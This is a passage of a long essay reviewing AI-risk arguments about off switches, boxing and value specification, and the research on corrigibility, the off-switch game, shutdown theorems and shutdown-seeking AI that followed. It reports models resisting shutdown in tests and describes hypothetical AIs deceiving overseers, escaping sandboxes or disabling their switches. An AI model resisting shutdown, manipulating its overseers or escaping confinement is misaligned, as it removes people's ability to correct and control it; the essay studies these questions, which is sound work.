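Russell's exchange with the roboticist Rodney Brooks shows that a writer can name an opponent and still reply unfairly. Brooks thought no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for people. Russell replied that such a program is inevitable, given how Brooks describes the case. He argued that if the best plan for achieving a goal harms people, the goal must have left out something they value, and the machine will not treat the harm as a problem.

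But Russell also said that the machine may well be aware of the harm, which is all that Brooks literally claimed. Russell refuted a further step, that a machine aware of the harm would stop. Brooks probably intended that step, since his remark would otherwise be little comfort to anyone. Russell therefore answered the likely argument, but he should have said that he accepted the literal claim.

Russell was more careful with Pinker. He noted that Pinker accepts the orthogonality thesis, having written that a machine's goals are separate from its intelligence. Pinker also argued that a brilliant machine would not cause havoc through an elementary misunderstanding, because intelligence includes working out what a speaker means. Russell answered that a machine built to pursue fixed goals has no reason to care about goals it was not given. He then credited both men with a useful clue, that people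 find such behaviour stupid because they notice when others are displeased and usually want to avoid displeasing them.

His answer on boxing also addressed a strong version of the idea. He considered an oracle with read-only access to human knowledge that can answer only yes or no, or give a probability. He thought it would have reason to escape to get more computing power, or to make its questioners ask only easy questions. He then tried to repair the design. Engineers could build the oracle to give only conclusions that follow from its information, and could check this mathematically. But the part of the machine that decides which calculations to run would still have a reason to seek more computing power, so that it could reason faster.

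Russell concluded more than these replies support. He allowed that reasonable objections might exist, but wrote that he had yet to see one. He also complained that sceptics had failed to explain why a superintelligence would "necessarily remain under human control". He was demanding a guarantee, but sceptics need to show only that losing control is unlikely enough for the worry to be exaggerated.

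### Invented and real opponents

Yudkowsky often argues through dialogues with invented speakers. In one from 2018, a sceptic called Alfonso questions a researcher called Beth about how to aim a rocket at the Moon, as an analogy for giving an AI the right goal. Philosophers have taught this way since Plato, and an invented speaker can express a view that real people hold. But Yudkowsky writes both parts, so no real sceptic can object within the dialogue if Beth misunderstands the sceptic's view.

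Yudkowsky has also argued at length with real people. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* is a written conversation between him and Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten. They discussed a better version of "program it to be nice", in which people raise an AI much as parents raise a child. Unlike an invented speaker, Alexander could interrupt, and Yudkowsky told him to do so, especially if something already sounded wrong.

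Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to animals that grow thicker coats in cold weather. The cold triggers the growth but doesn't contain the instructions for it, so an animal of another species exposed to the same cold may not grow a thicker coat. Similarly, a good upbringing works on a child because human brains already contain the machinery that responds to it, and an AI may lack that machinery. This answers a serious version of the proposal, but it leaves open whether training could build the machinery as well as trigger it.

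Risk writers have also taken on real, strong opponents by attacking one another's most careful proposals. Russell's research centre at Berkeley wants machines that try to satisfy human preferences while remaining unsure what those preferences are, so that they have a reason to accept correction. Yudkowsky's institute replied that such a machine needs people only until it has learned all it can from them, and will then act on its best guess, even if the guess is wrong and people object. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour.

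### The charge in print

People who say that nobody supported the simple proposals mostly do so in conversation and online comments, and it is hard to find anyone who has made this charge at length in print. Published critics usually complain about how a risk writer treated a single idea. Hibbard, for example, asked Yudkowsky not to assume a poor implementation of Hibbard's plan. LeCun came closer to the general charge in 2019, when he said that only someone unbelievably stupid would build the machine Russell described.

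Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book had other reasons for doubting it. Lawfare's reviewer, for instance, called the central thesis unproven because it depends on several uncertain steps. That objection would apply even if Yudkowsky and Soares had named someone who supported each simple proposal.

The researcher Quintin Pope made a more technical case in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reply to a podcast interview. Yudkowsky compares training to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception, and concludes that training may also fail to give a machine the intended goals. Pope objected that evolution shaped human minds only indirectly, through genes that influence how a brain learns, while engineers train the whole AI system directly and can penalise bad behaviour when they see it. This is a reason for optimism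 that doesn't rely on unplugging the AI, confining it or giving it a list of rules, so risk writers who have refuted those three fixes still have to answer it. It doesn't show that training will succeed, since engineers can penalise only the behaviour they notice.

Some of the explicit accusations of straw-manning in print come from risk writers, against their critics. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence reported no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat. Russell called this an attack on a straw man, because the case for worry doesn't depend on the threat being close, and he quoted Bostrom saying so in *Superintelligence*. He also pointed out that *Popular Science* had based its article about unworried AI researchers on four people, who had all told the magazine that long-term safety was important.

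Risk writers and their allies have made similar mistakes. In 2023 a blogger who took their side wrote that LeCun saw zero threat from AI. A reader objected that this wasn't in the linked post, and suggested that LeCun thought people could probably manage the problem in several ways and should press ahead. The blogger still thought the description was fair, but changed the line. The reader's version is much harder to refute, because pointing to a possible danger doesn't contradict it.

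### One safeguard or several

A stronger form of the charge is that the proposals had supporters, but risk writers refuted the claim that these fixes would be enough on their own, while their best opponents were proposing them as one layer of protection among several. The wording of the refutations partly supports this. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can ensure safety "merely through a list of axioms or rules", and that the hope of moral machines "can't guarantee our safety". Both statements are true, but an opponent who never promised a guarantee can agree with them.

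For example, they object that that hope depends on three separate assumptions about moral truth and how a machine would respond to it. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only about 51%. That is far too low for anyone who wants to rely on the hope alone, but it would be a lot for someone who regards the hope as one source of reassurance among several.

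Hendrycks and colleagues do recommend multiple layers of defence for AI companies, and they end their answer about shutdown by proposing an international off switch for AI development. Russell also accepted that the off switch had been useful when machines were stupid and could do little, because people who gave a machine the wrong objective had a good chance of switching it off, fixing it and trying again.

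It is still fair to ask whether the refutations would work against a combination of safeguards. Suppose a machine has to get past a switch, a box and a set of built-in restraints, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the machine is clever enough to defeat all of them. The total chance of failure is then

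0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%, and adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would barely reduce it.

The risk writers' best answer to a layered case is therefore that the layers share a weakness. The standard refutations of the switch and the box both assume a machine that can outthink the people guarding it, and such a machine might get past every safeguard they designed. So the refutations have some force against layers too. How much depends on the 5% figure, which the two sides dispute and which refuting the proposals one at a time does not establish. The answer is also weaker against a safeguard that changes the machine's goals, since a machine with good goals would not try to get past the others.

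Bostrom's machine that never stops recounting its paperclips raises a similar question about whether the refutation answered the strongest opposing case. A sceptic can reply that no business would want such a machine. If the order is worth $10,000, raising the machine's certainty from 99.999% to 99.9999% is worth nine cents, so a machine that weighed costs would stop once another count cost more than that.

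Bostrom had allowed for this by saying the machine would keep testing only while it had nothing better to do. The sceptic's reply shows that a sensible design can avoid the problem in this example. Risk writers answer, as Russell did to LeCun's penalties, that the costs must then cover everything that matters. If the machine can make money, for example, it may earn enough to pay for any number of counts.

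### Barnett's argument about human values

Another strong version of the charge concerns the proposal to "program it to be nice". On this view, the risk writers assumed a machine would take instructions absurdly literally, and language models have shown that it won't.

Matthew Barnett made a careful argument of this kind in October 2023. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, divided the problem into two tasks:

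1. Find a function *U* that judges how good any outcome is about as accurately as an ordinary person would.
2. Build a machine that actually tries to make *U* as high as possible.

Barnett argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger had presented both tasks as hard, and that GPT-4 had made the first look much easier. GPT-4 could usually label outcomes correctly as good or bad. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a model about any outcome and use its answers as *U*. He concluded that the three should consider alignment somewhat easier than they had before.

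He was not saying that GPT-4 cared about human values. Nor was he saying that the three had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and he warned against that reading at the top of the essay. His first task also requires more than understanding, because a machine that understands people may lie about what it knows or say nothing.

Barnett had good evidence that the institute considered the first task difficult. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI. He said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

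#### Understanding values and acting on them

Yudkowsky's side replied that the hard part had always been getting a machine to care. Much of the dispute was about his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which he imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a chosen outcome happens. In his example, your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you set the pump to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump has an emergency button for wishes you regret, but a falling beam kills you before you can press it.

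In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that people were misrepresenting the essay. He wrote that it is about how much information human values contain, which affects how hard it is to make a machine want the right thing, and that it was never about what a superintelligence could understand or predict. The story supports him, since the pump has no mind and doesn't accept English, and so can't misunderstand anyone. The essay also concludes that a safe genie must share all of its owner's standards of judgement, which takes more than knowing what they are.

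The note's claim that the example is not about an AI at all is less convincing. Readers had good reason to take a story about a powerful device that grants badly worded wishes as a parable about AI, and one reader who later reviewed the dispute called the denial implausible. The note also does not refute Barnett's argument, since he had already agreed that understanding is different from caring.

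Yudkowsky's first response to Barnett, in the comments, made the same mistake as many other replies. He warned against concluding that he had once expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding humans. Barnett answered that he had never claimed that, and guessed that Yudkowsky was replying to a type of critic he had met many times before. Yudkowsky had attacked a straw man, probably not deliberately, even though Barnett was there to object.

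#### Whether a usable description of values helps

The remaining disagreement is about how much progress on the first task helps with the second. Yudkowsky compared progress on the first task to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might use the bearings if anyone could build it, but a lack of good bearings is not why nobody can. Another critic pointed out that engineers could also program a machine to phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this solves alignment.

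Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model can be part of the system and see everything the system is considering. That is an advantage, but it helps only if the rest of the system follows the model's judgement, and getting it to do so is Barnett's second task.

*U* might also be accurate about ordinary outcomes but wrong about the strange ones that a powerful machine can find. How much this matters depends on the kind of errors *U* makes. Suppose a machine scores a million plans, and each score is the plan's true value plus a random error. If values and errors follow the same bell curve, the winning plan will score about 6.9 standard deviations above average, and about half of that will be error. Its true value will still be about 3.4 standard deviations above average, better than roughly 99.97% of the plans, so an imperfect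 *U* would do well in this case.

If almost all the scores are accurate but a few terrible plans get enormous scores by mistake, the machine will choose one of those plans. The exploding building is an error of this second kind, as were the smiling dolls in Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard. GPT-4's good answers to everyday moral questions show that most of its scores are reasonable, but they can't rule out such mistakes among plans nobody has thought to ask about.

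#### What the risk writers had not expected

The claim that the old refutations assumed machines would misunderstand people is therefore mostly false. In an agenda that Barnett himself quotes, MIRI wrote that building a system smart enough to work out the intended goals is not sufficient, because the system must also pursue them. MIRI had said much the same to Davis in 2015. But Mickey's broom and similar stories did make machine stupidity look like the danger, so readers who took that lesson were not careless.

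The risk writers were wrong about when AI would learn to handle language. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 does before it could match people at science in general. Barnett suspected that they had expected language understanding to arrive too late to help with alignment. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. On that view, a machine would not understand moral language until it was almost too powerful to control, so programmers would have to write its goals without the help of such a machine. Davis's plan to have an AI follow a standard written in plain language therefore looks more practical now than it did when MIRI answered him.

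A year later Barnett restated his point more simply. He recalled that around 2015 many people on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, expected a general AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme. He wrote that language models usually do what their users mean. He admitted that people had misread the original essay partly because of its careless wording.

The restatement fairly criticises the old picture as a description of those models. It is a weaker criticism of the picture as a forecast, because a system trained to achieve results over long tasks may behave less like a chatbot and more like the optimiser in the old examples. One reader who found Barnett's essay extremely important also thought the discussion had failed to make progress, partly because of its confrontational tone.

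### The defence that short answers are only short answers

Risk writers can reply that critics expect too much from a short answer. It is meant for people who ask a common question, and doesn't imply that nobody has a better argument. A reader of Hendrycks and colleagues' overview who wonders why people can't just shut an AI down deserves an answer before hearing about layered defences.

In 2021, Yudkowsky made a similar point about his own arguments. The safety researcher Rohin Shah had drafted a newsletter summary of Yudkowsky's discussion with another researcher, Richard Ngo, and described part of it as Yudkowsky's "main argument". In emails with Shah, Yudkowsky asked people to stop using that phrase unless he had used it himself. He said he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions and would have stressed other things if Ngo had asked something else.

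Risk writers can reasonably ask readers not to treat a reply to Ngo as a complete theory, but they should then read sceptics' remarks the same way. LeCun said "You can turn it off" in reply to Russell's coffee robot example, and Kaku suggested his chip when an interviewer asked about the singularity.

The defence works well for the 12 questions and for the companion website, where readers can choose what they want answered. It doesn't work as well for Russell's article, headlined "Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong". An editor may have written the headline, but the article's closing summary also says that the sceptics have failed to make their case. Although the article is presented as an answer to experts, Russell spends part of it on arguments that he himself says hardly merit refutation, and he responds to the off-switch argument without quoting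 any living expert who relied on it.

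## What ideas came out of the refutations

Even a refutation aimed at the wrong opponent can lead to useful research. An idea from these refutations counts here as lasting if it meets three conditions:

- People can state it without mentioning a naive opponent.
- Other researchers have built on it.
- It could turn out to be wrong.

"You can't just unplug it" fails the first condition, because it makes sense only as a reply to someone. A theorem can meet the last condition even though a correct proof stays correct, because the proof shows only what follows from its assumptions, and these may not fit any machine that people build.

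### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2008) began *The basic AI drives* with the view of an imaginary naive reader: "One might imagine that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless". He then used the chess robot to argue against it. In 2016 he made the argument in one sentence, without the imaginary reader.

Omohundro predicted that the robot would resist shutdown and also try to break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Bostrom turned these drives into the instrumental convergence thesis, and most of the research on shutdown described below starts from one or the other.

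It is less clear what would show that Omohundro was wrong. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so if a machine lets people switch it off, a supporter can say that its training counteracted the drive. The claim is easier to test for a particular kind of machine and situation. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives an exception to the drive to preserve one's goals. An agent might do better by changing its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to make deals with it.

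Experiments on current models give mixed evidence. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, discusses a larger version of Palisade's shutdown test, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models the same kind of maths problems and the same warning of shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining exactly how to shut down.

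The models may have been protecting an unfinished task, as Omohundro would expect, or they may not have known which instruction to follow. The effect of clearer instructions supports the second explanation. But it doesn't refute Omohundro, because a machine whose goals include obeying shutdown instructions has less reason to resist.

### Corrigibility

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) turned a refutation of the off switch into a design problem. The paper describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. The AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong then asked how to remove the AI's reason for doing so.

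Armstrong's answer was to correct the AI's utility function. Suppose the AI expects a value of 100 if it survives and 0 if the explosives go off. The designers add 100 to the value of every outcome in which the explosives go off. If the chance of an explosion is *p*, the AI now expects 100*p* + 100(1 − *p*), which is 100 whatever *p* is, so it gains nothing by tampering with the detonator. Armstrong thought the AI might still betray people, but without first disarming the explosives, so people could destroy it. He also warned that an AI able to rewrite itself might undermine the correction.

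Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who include Armstrong and Yudkowsky, made the goal broader. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. At a minimum, it must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not manipulate or deceive them;
3. repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault;
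4. preserve their ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

They used a shutdown button as a small test case. Suppose an agent values its ordinary work at 10 and there is a 30% chance that the programmers press the button. It can trick them into lowering that chance to 10%, or behave so alarmingly that the chance rises to 90%. Either trick takes effort and reduces the value of its work to 9. The agent's best choice depends on how much its designers make it value shutting down after someone presses the button:

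| Value of shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Lowers the chance of shutdown | Raises the chance of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 13.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only if shutting down is worth between 5.5 and about 10.2. The less the agent loses by using the tricks, the more this range narrows towards exactly 10. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that the agent has a reason to prevent a shutdown if this value is too low, and a reason to cause one if it is too high. They warned that an agent with a reason to cause a shutdown might deliberately do harm so that people would press the button.

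Armstrong's correction sets the value of shutdown so that the agent is indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed, but this also leaves the agent no particular reason to repair a broken button. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements and called the problem "wide-open".

They also rejected penalties of the kind LeCun would defend on Facebook four years later. If an agent gains from deceiving its programmers but is penalized for deception, it has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that its definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared adding such a penalty to building a cooler into a toaster that burns bread. Risk writers had thus already published an answer to one of LeCun's better arguments, and it was much more useful than another explanation of why unplugging an AI might fail.

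Other researchers have developed the idea further. *Human Control* (2023) describes a variant called causal indifference, which scores an agent on what it would do if told to continue and what it would do if told to stop, regardless of how likely each instruction is. Under certain conditions, including that its human supervisor stays vigilant, this agent obeys and doesn't build helpers that ignore shutdown. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than specifying all of human value. Corrigibility is a goal for designers, so it can't be true or false, but several proposed ways of achieving it have failed.

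### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a reason a robot might have to keep its switch working. In their off-switch game, the robot wants whatever the person wants but isn't certain what that is. It has a plan worth *U* to the person, and *U* may be negative. The robot can do one of three things:

- carry out the plan at once, bypassing the switch;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
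- announce the plan and wait, so the person can allow it or switch the robot off.

A perfectly rational person who knows *U* allows the plan if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. Writing E for the average over everything the robot thinks possible, weighted by probability, the robot's gain from waiting rather than taking its next best option is

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

The first term is the value of waiting, since the person stops every harmful plan. The second is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is better. The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

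Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that *U* is 10 and a 20% chance that it is −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person would stop the bad plan. The robot expects to gain 4 more by leaving the switch alone, even though it thinks its plan is probably good.

People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever kind of plan it is, waiting is worth

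8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This is more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. Above one third, by its own estimate, the robot serves the person better if it ignores the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say the car should not offer the child a big red off switch.

They assumed a more forgiving pattern of error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. For example, a person might wrongly stop the good plan 12% of the time but wrongly allow the much worse one only 2% of the time. Waiting would then be worth about 7.

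The robot tolerates less human error as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that *U* is 10, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the robot waits only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. MIRI raised the same difficulty about a machine that has learned all it can from people. Designers can't solve it by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with little idea of what people want is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

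Being uncertain about the wrong thing doesn't help either. In 2015 Soares and colleagues described an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and try to find out, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this by assuming that the robot is uncertain about what people really want and treats a press of the switch as evidence of it, but engineers would have to build a robot that meets this assumption.

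Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out another limit: in their model, the robot can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

Other researchers have found the game useful partly because they can change one assumption at a time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts it as a standard game of incomplete information, in which a chance move determines the value of the plan. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't always enough, as the example with *e* above one third shows.

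### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The robot in the off-switch game has to care about what people want. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asked what developers could do if they didn't know how to build such a robot. They might settle for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses it, and otherwise does its job well. He proved three theorems that suggest why even this agent is hard to build.

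According to the first, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. This follows only under certain conditions, such as that the agent plans at least one step ahead and has no aversion to tampering with the button in itself.

The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. It might run for a short or long time and find between zero and five facts in either case, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer when two runs are equally long. If it can also compare any two runs consistently, it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between finding three facts in a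 short run and three in a long one, it must prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one, which gives it a reason to avoid an early shutdown.

The third theorem says that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 now will also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. But an agent with no patience would be of little use.

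An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the conditions, so Thornley treats them as a list of places to look for a solution. He has explored dropping the requirement that an agent can compare any two runs. The agent would then have no preference between runs of different lengths, even if one were slightly improved. Indifference would not work as well, because a slight improvement to one run would make the agent prefer it.

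Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents along these lines in small grid games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently in games of either length and to choose the length roughly at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this wastes opportunities. If a short game yields one coin and a long one ten, an agent that picks each length half the time averages 5.5 coins, while one that always extends the game gets ten. The paper calls this loss a "safety tax" and questions whether it is justified before anyone has shown that resistance to shutdown is a serious threat.

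*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes that an instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, so that no number of facts or coins could outweigh obeying it. Designers would still have to make sure that the agent doesn't stop people from giving the instruction.

Lawyers have taken up the theorems too. *The Law of Stop* (2026) uses them to argue that regulators could set operating conditions for AI agents similar to the speed limits, following-distance rules and braking standards that keep a driver's ability to stop adequate to the danger.

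### AI that wants to be shut down

The standard refutation is that nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an exception, an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would control the switch and shut the AI down in return for useful work. If it became capable enough to reach the switch on its own, it would turn itself off, which would also warn its developers about what it could do.

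Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), adds two sandboxes, one inside the other. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any dangerous ability can escape it and reach the off switch just outside. For example, the developers could make the AI shut down as soon as it visits a particular website. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the internet would go there first. Until it can escape, the AI's best option is to do the work people give it.

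Soares and colleagues identified the obvious danger, that such an AI might manipulate or frighten people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem. Conitzer worries that the AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or might first build other AIs to make sure it stays off. He also worries that if the AI keeps shutting itself down, its owners may keep strengthening the inner sandbox until the AI can do something dangerous but can't reach the switch.

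The idea of giving an AI the goal of being shut down depends more directly on the refutation than any other discussed here, since it reverses the incentive to resist shutdown. Developers could test it on weak systems by checking whether the systems shut themselves down when they find a way to do so. A successful test would not show that a much more capable system had learned the same goal.

### Boxes and the limits of answers

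The lasting idea from the argument over boxing is that a machine confined to answering questions can still affect the world through people who act on its answers. This matters even if nobody believes in a perfect box, and it applies to the Oracle AI designs that risk writers themselves studied.

Conitzer considers a plan in which people seal the machine completely in a box, let it work on their scientific questions, shut it down, and only then read what it wrote. The writing could still trick them into restarting the machine outside the box. Conitzer suggests the machine may have a reason to try this, even though it will be off by then, because it may suspect that someone is already reading.

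Researchers have also asked whether a very capable AI has to be an agent with goals. Drexler, who had suggested confining AI in 1986, argued by 2017 that a collection of specialised tools could become superhuman without any part of it pursuing long-term plans. Bostrom and others reply, according to Everitt and colleagues, that developers will be tempted to give the tools more general abilities. Everitt and colleagues add that a system of tools might start to behave like an agent. Either position could be proved wrong, unlike a general warning that clever machines will escape confinement.

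### Specifying values and learning them

Refuting "program it to be nice" drew attention to a problem that engineers also meet in ordinary work. A machine that searches for the highest score may get it in a way its designers never considered. Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which researchers used a computer to evolve an oscillator circuit. One solution turned part of the circuit board into a radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. In another case, an agent put a bucket over its head because researchers had rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see.

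A machine sometimes learns the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to value collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Designers can fix a badly written reward and still have this problem, so distinguishing bad rewards from wrongly learned goals has been more useful than repeating that a machine will take instructions too literally.

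One response is to have machines learn their objectives from people. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, developed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot share an objective that only the person knows, and the robot learns about it from what the person does. The off-switch game is a simple case of this. The robot remains uncertain about what people want, whereas Hibbard's superintelligence would have a ready-made recogniser of happiness.

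### Which ideas needed the refutation?

Many of these ideas drew on older work that had nothing to do with sceptics about AI risk:

| Idea | Older or independent roots | What the debate over simple proposals added |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro's drives | The economics of rational choice | A reason to expect resistance to shutdown |
| Corrigibility | Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments | The design problem itself |
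| Off-switch game | The value of information; contracts between employers and employees | The question of when a robot will defer |
| Shutdown theorems | Decision theory | The shutdown button as a test case |
| Limits on question-answering systems | Lampson's confinement problem | A machine that persuades its keepers |
| Difficulty of specifying values | Wiener's warning about purposes; engineering failures | Extreme cases, such as Midas and the paperclips |
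| Learning objectives from people | Digital assistants that infer a user's goal | A reason for the machine to stay uncertain |

The off-switch game draws on economics. By a standard theorem, free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average, and in the game the person's choice whether to switch the robot off gives it free information about whether its plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare the robot to an employee whose contract can't cover every situation.

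The research on shutdown drew the most on the refutations, because Armstrong, and Soares and colleagues, began with a machine that has a reason to disable its switch. Omohundro had hoped for this kind of engineering work in 2008. But the researchers needed only the argument and could have done the same work if nobody had ever trusted an off switch, so the value of their research doesn't show that the simple proposals had serious supporters. It does count against the critics' claim that refuting those proposals added little to anyone's understanding.

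### The 2026 critique of instrumental convergence

Much of this work assumes that capable machines will tend to resist shutdown or seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of that assumption is strong enough to support warnings of an existential catastrophe. He doesn't dispute that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, but he objects that agents often forgo something useful because they also care about other things. For example, money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Risk writers therefore have to show that many machines would seek power and would go as far as permanently disempowering humanity.

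Some researchers have tried to prove a general tendency by counting possible goals. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that an agent does better by keeping its options open under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. In a simplified case, an agent could end up in one of four states, one of which is being shut down. If four different rewards are assigned to these states at random, shutdown gets the highest a quarter of the time, so most arrangements favour staying on.

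Thorstad replies with an imaginary place called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with nine states in Dreamland. Nine of the 12 states are now there, so the highest reward is in Dreamland three quarters of the time, and by the same method of counting, most agents would choose to go there. If this works, designers have an easy fix. But if a clever machine would see that Dreamland is much like being shut down, the number of states is little help in predicting what it will do.

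*Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes a similar objection to a later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which treats every reward function that fits an agent's training as equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal will probably not steal an albino snake, even if nobody has ever mentioned albino snakes to them. Similarly, a trained model carries over some of what it has learned to new situations. This is a good objection to assuming that these reward functions are equally likely, but how well models carry over the right lessons is still an open question.

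Thornley's theorems don't rely on counting, so the paper answers them differently. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. Likewise, a machine might prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when someone asks, especially if the request suggests that continuing would be disastrous. The reasoning comes from the off-switch game, in which the robot treats a press of the switch as evidence. This reply works only if the machine cares enough about what people want, and Thornley was looking for a design that would be safe even if it didn't.

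Thorstad's evidence that machines will have sensible values is weaker than his criticism of the theorems. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave good moral reasons. This shows that the model understood the objection, but not how a much more capable system would behave after training to get results. His criticism shows only that the leading arguments have not established that machines will seek power catastrophically, not that they are unlikely to seek power.

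If Thorstad is right, most of the ideas survive in a more modest form. The off-switch game still shows when a robot has a reason to defer, and Thornley's theorems still show which combinations of preferences would cause trouble. Developers would still want corrigible systems, because a machine can resist correction and do harm without wanting to take over the world. Operators could still be too slow to intervene, as Wiener warned, and companies could still depend on their AI systems, since neither problem requires the machine to want anything. But risk writers could no longer answer "just switch it off" by saying that almost any capable machine will resist. They would need evidence about the particular machine. Developers would also have less reason to accept a large loss of performance, like the one in the coin game, to guard against resistance that might never appear.

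## Whether the refutations changed anyone's mind

Critics say the refutations worked mainly as rhetoric. Whether they persuaded anyone bears on that charge only indirectly, since people can reject sound arguments and accept bad ones. Researchers have also mostly tested general arguments for worrying about AI, in which a reply to "just switch it off" was at most one part. No experiment seems to have tested the reply to a single simple proposal on its own.

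### Gates's follow-up

Gates's interviews came closest to testing the refutation of the off switch on AI researchers, because Gates argued back. In a talk about the interviews, Gates (2022) recalled that some researchers answered the instrumental argument by saying people could physically stop the AI. Gates often replied that an AI that could reason as well as a person might foresee this and prevent it, for example by uploading itself to the internet. Others suggested not telling the AI that anyone could shut it down, and Gates answered that it would probably work this out.

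Five to six months later, Gates contacted 86 of the researchers again, and 82 replied. Fifty-one percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to take a new action at work. If these percentages are of the 82 who replied, about 42 researchers reported a lasting effect and about 12 reported a new action.

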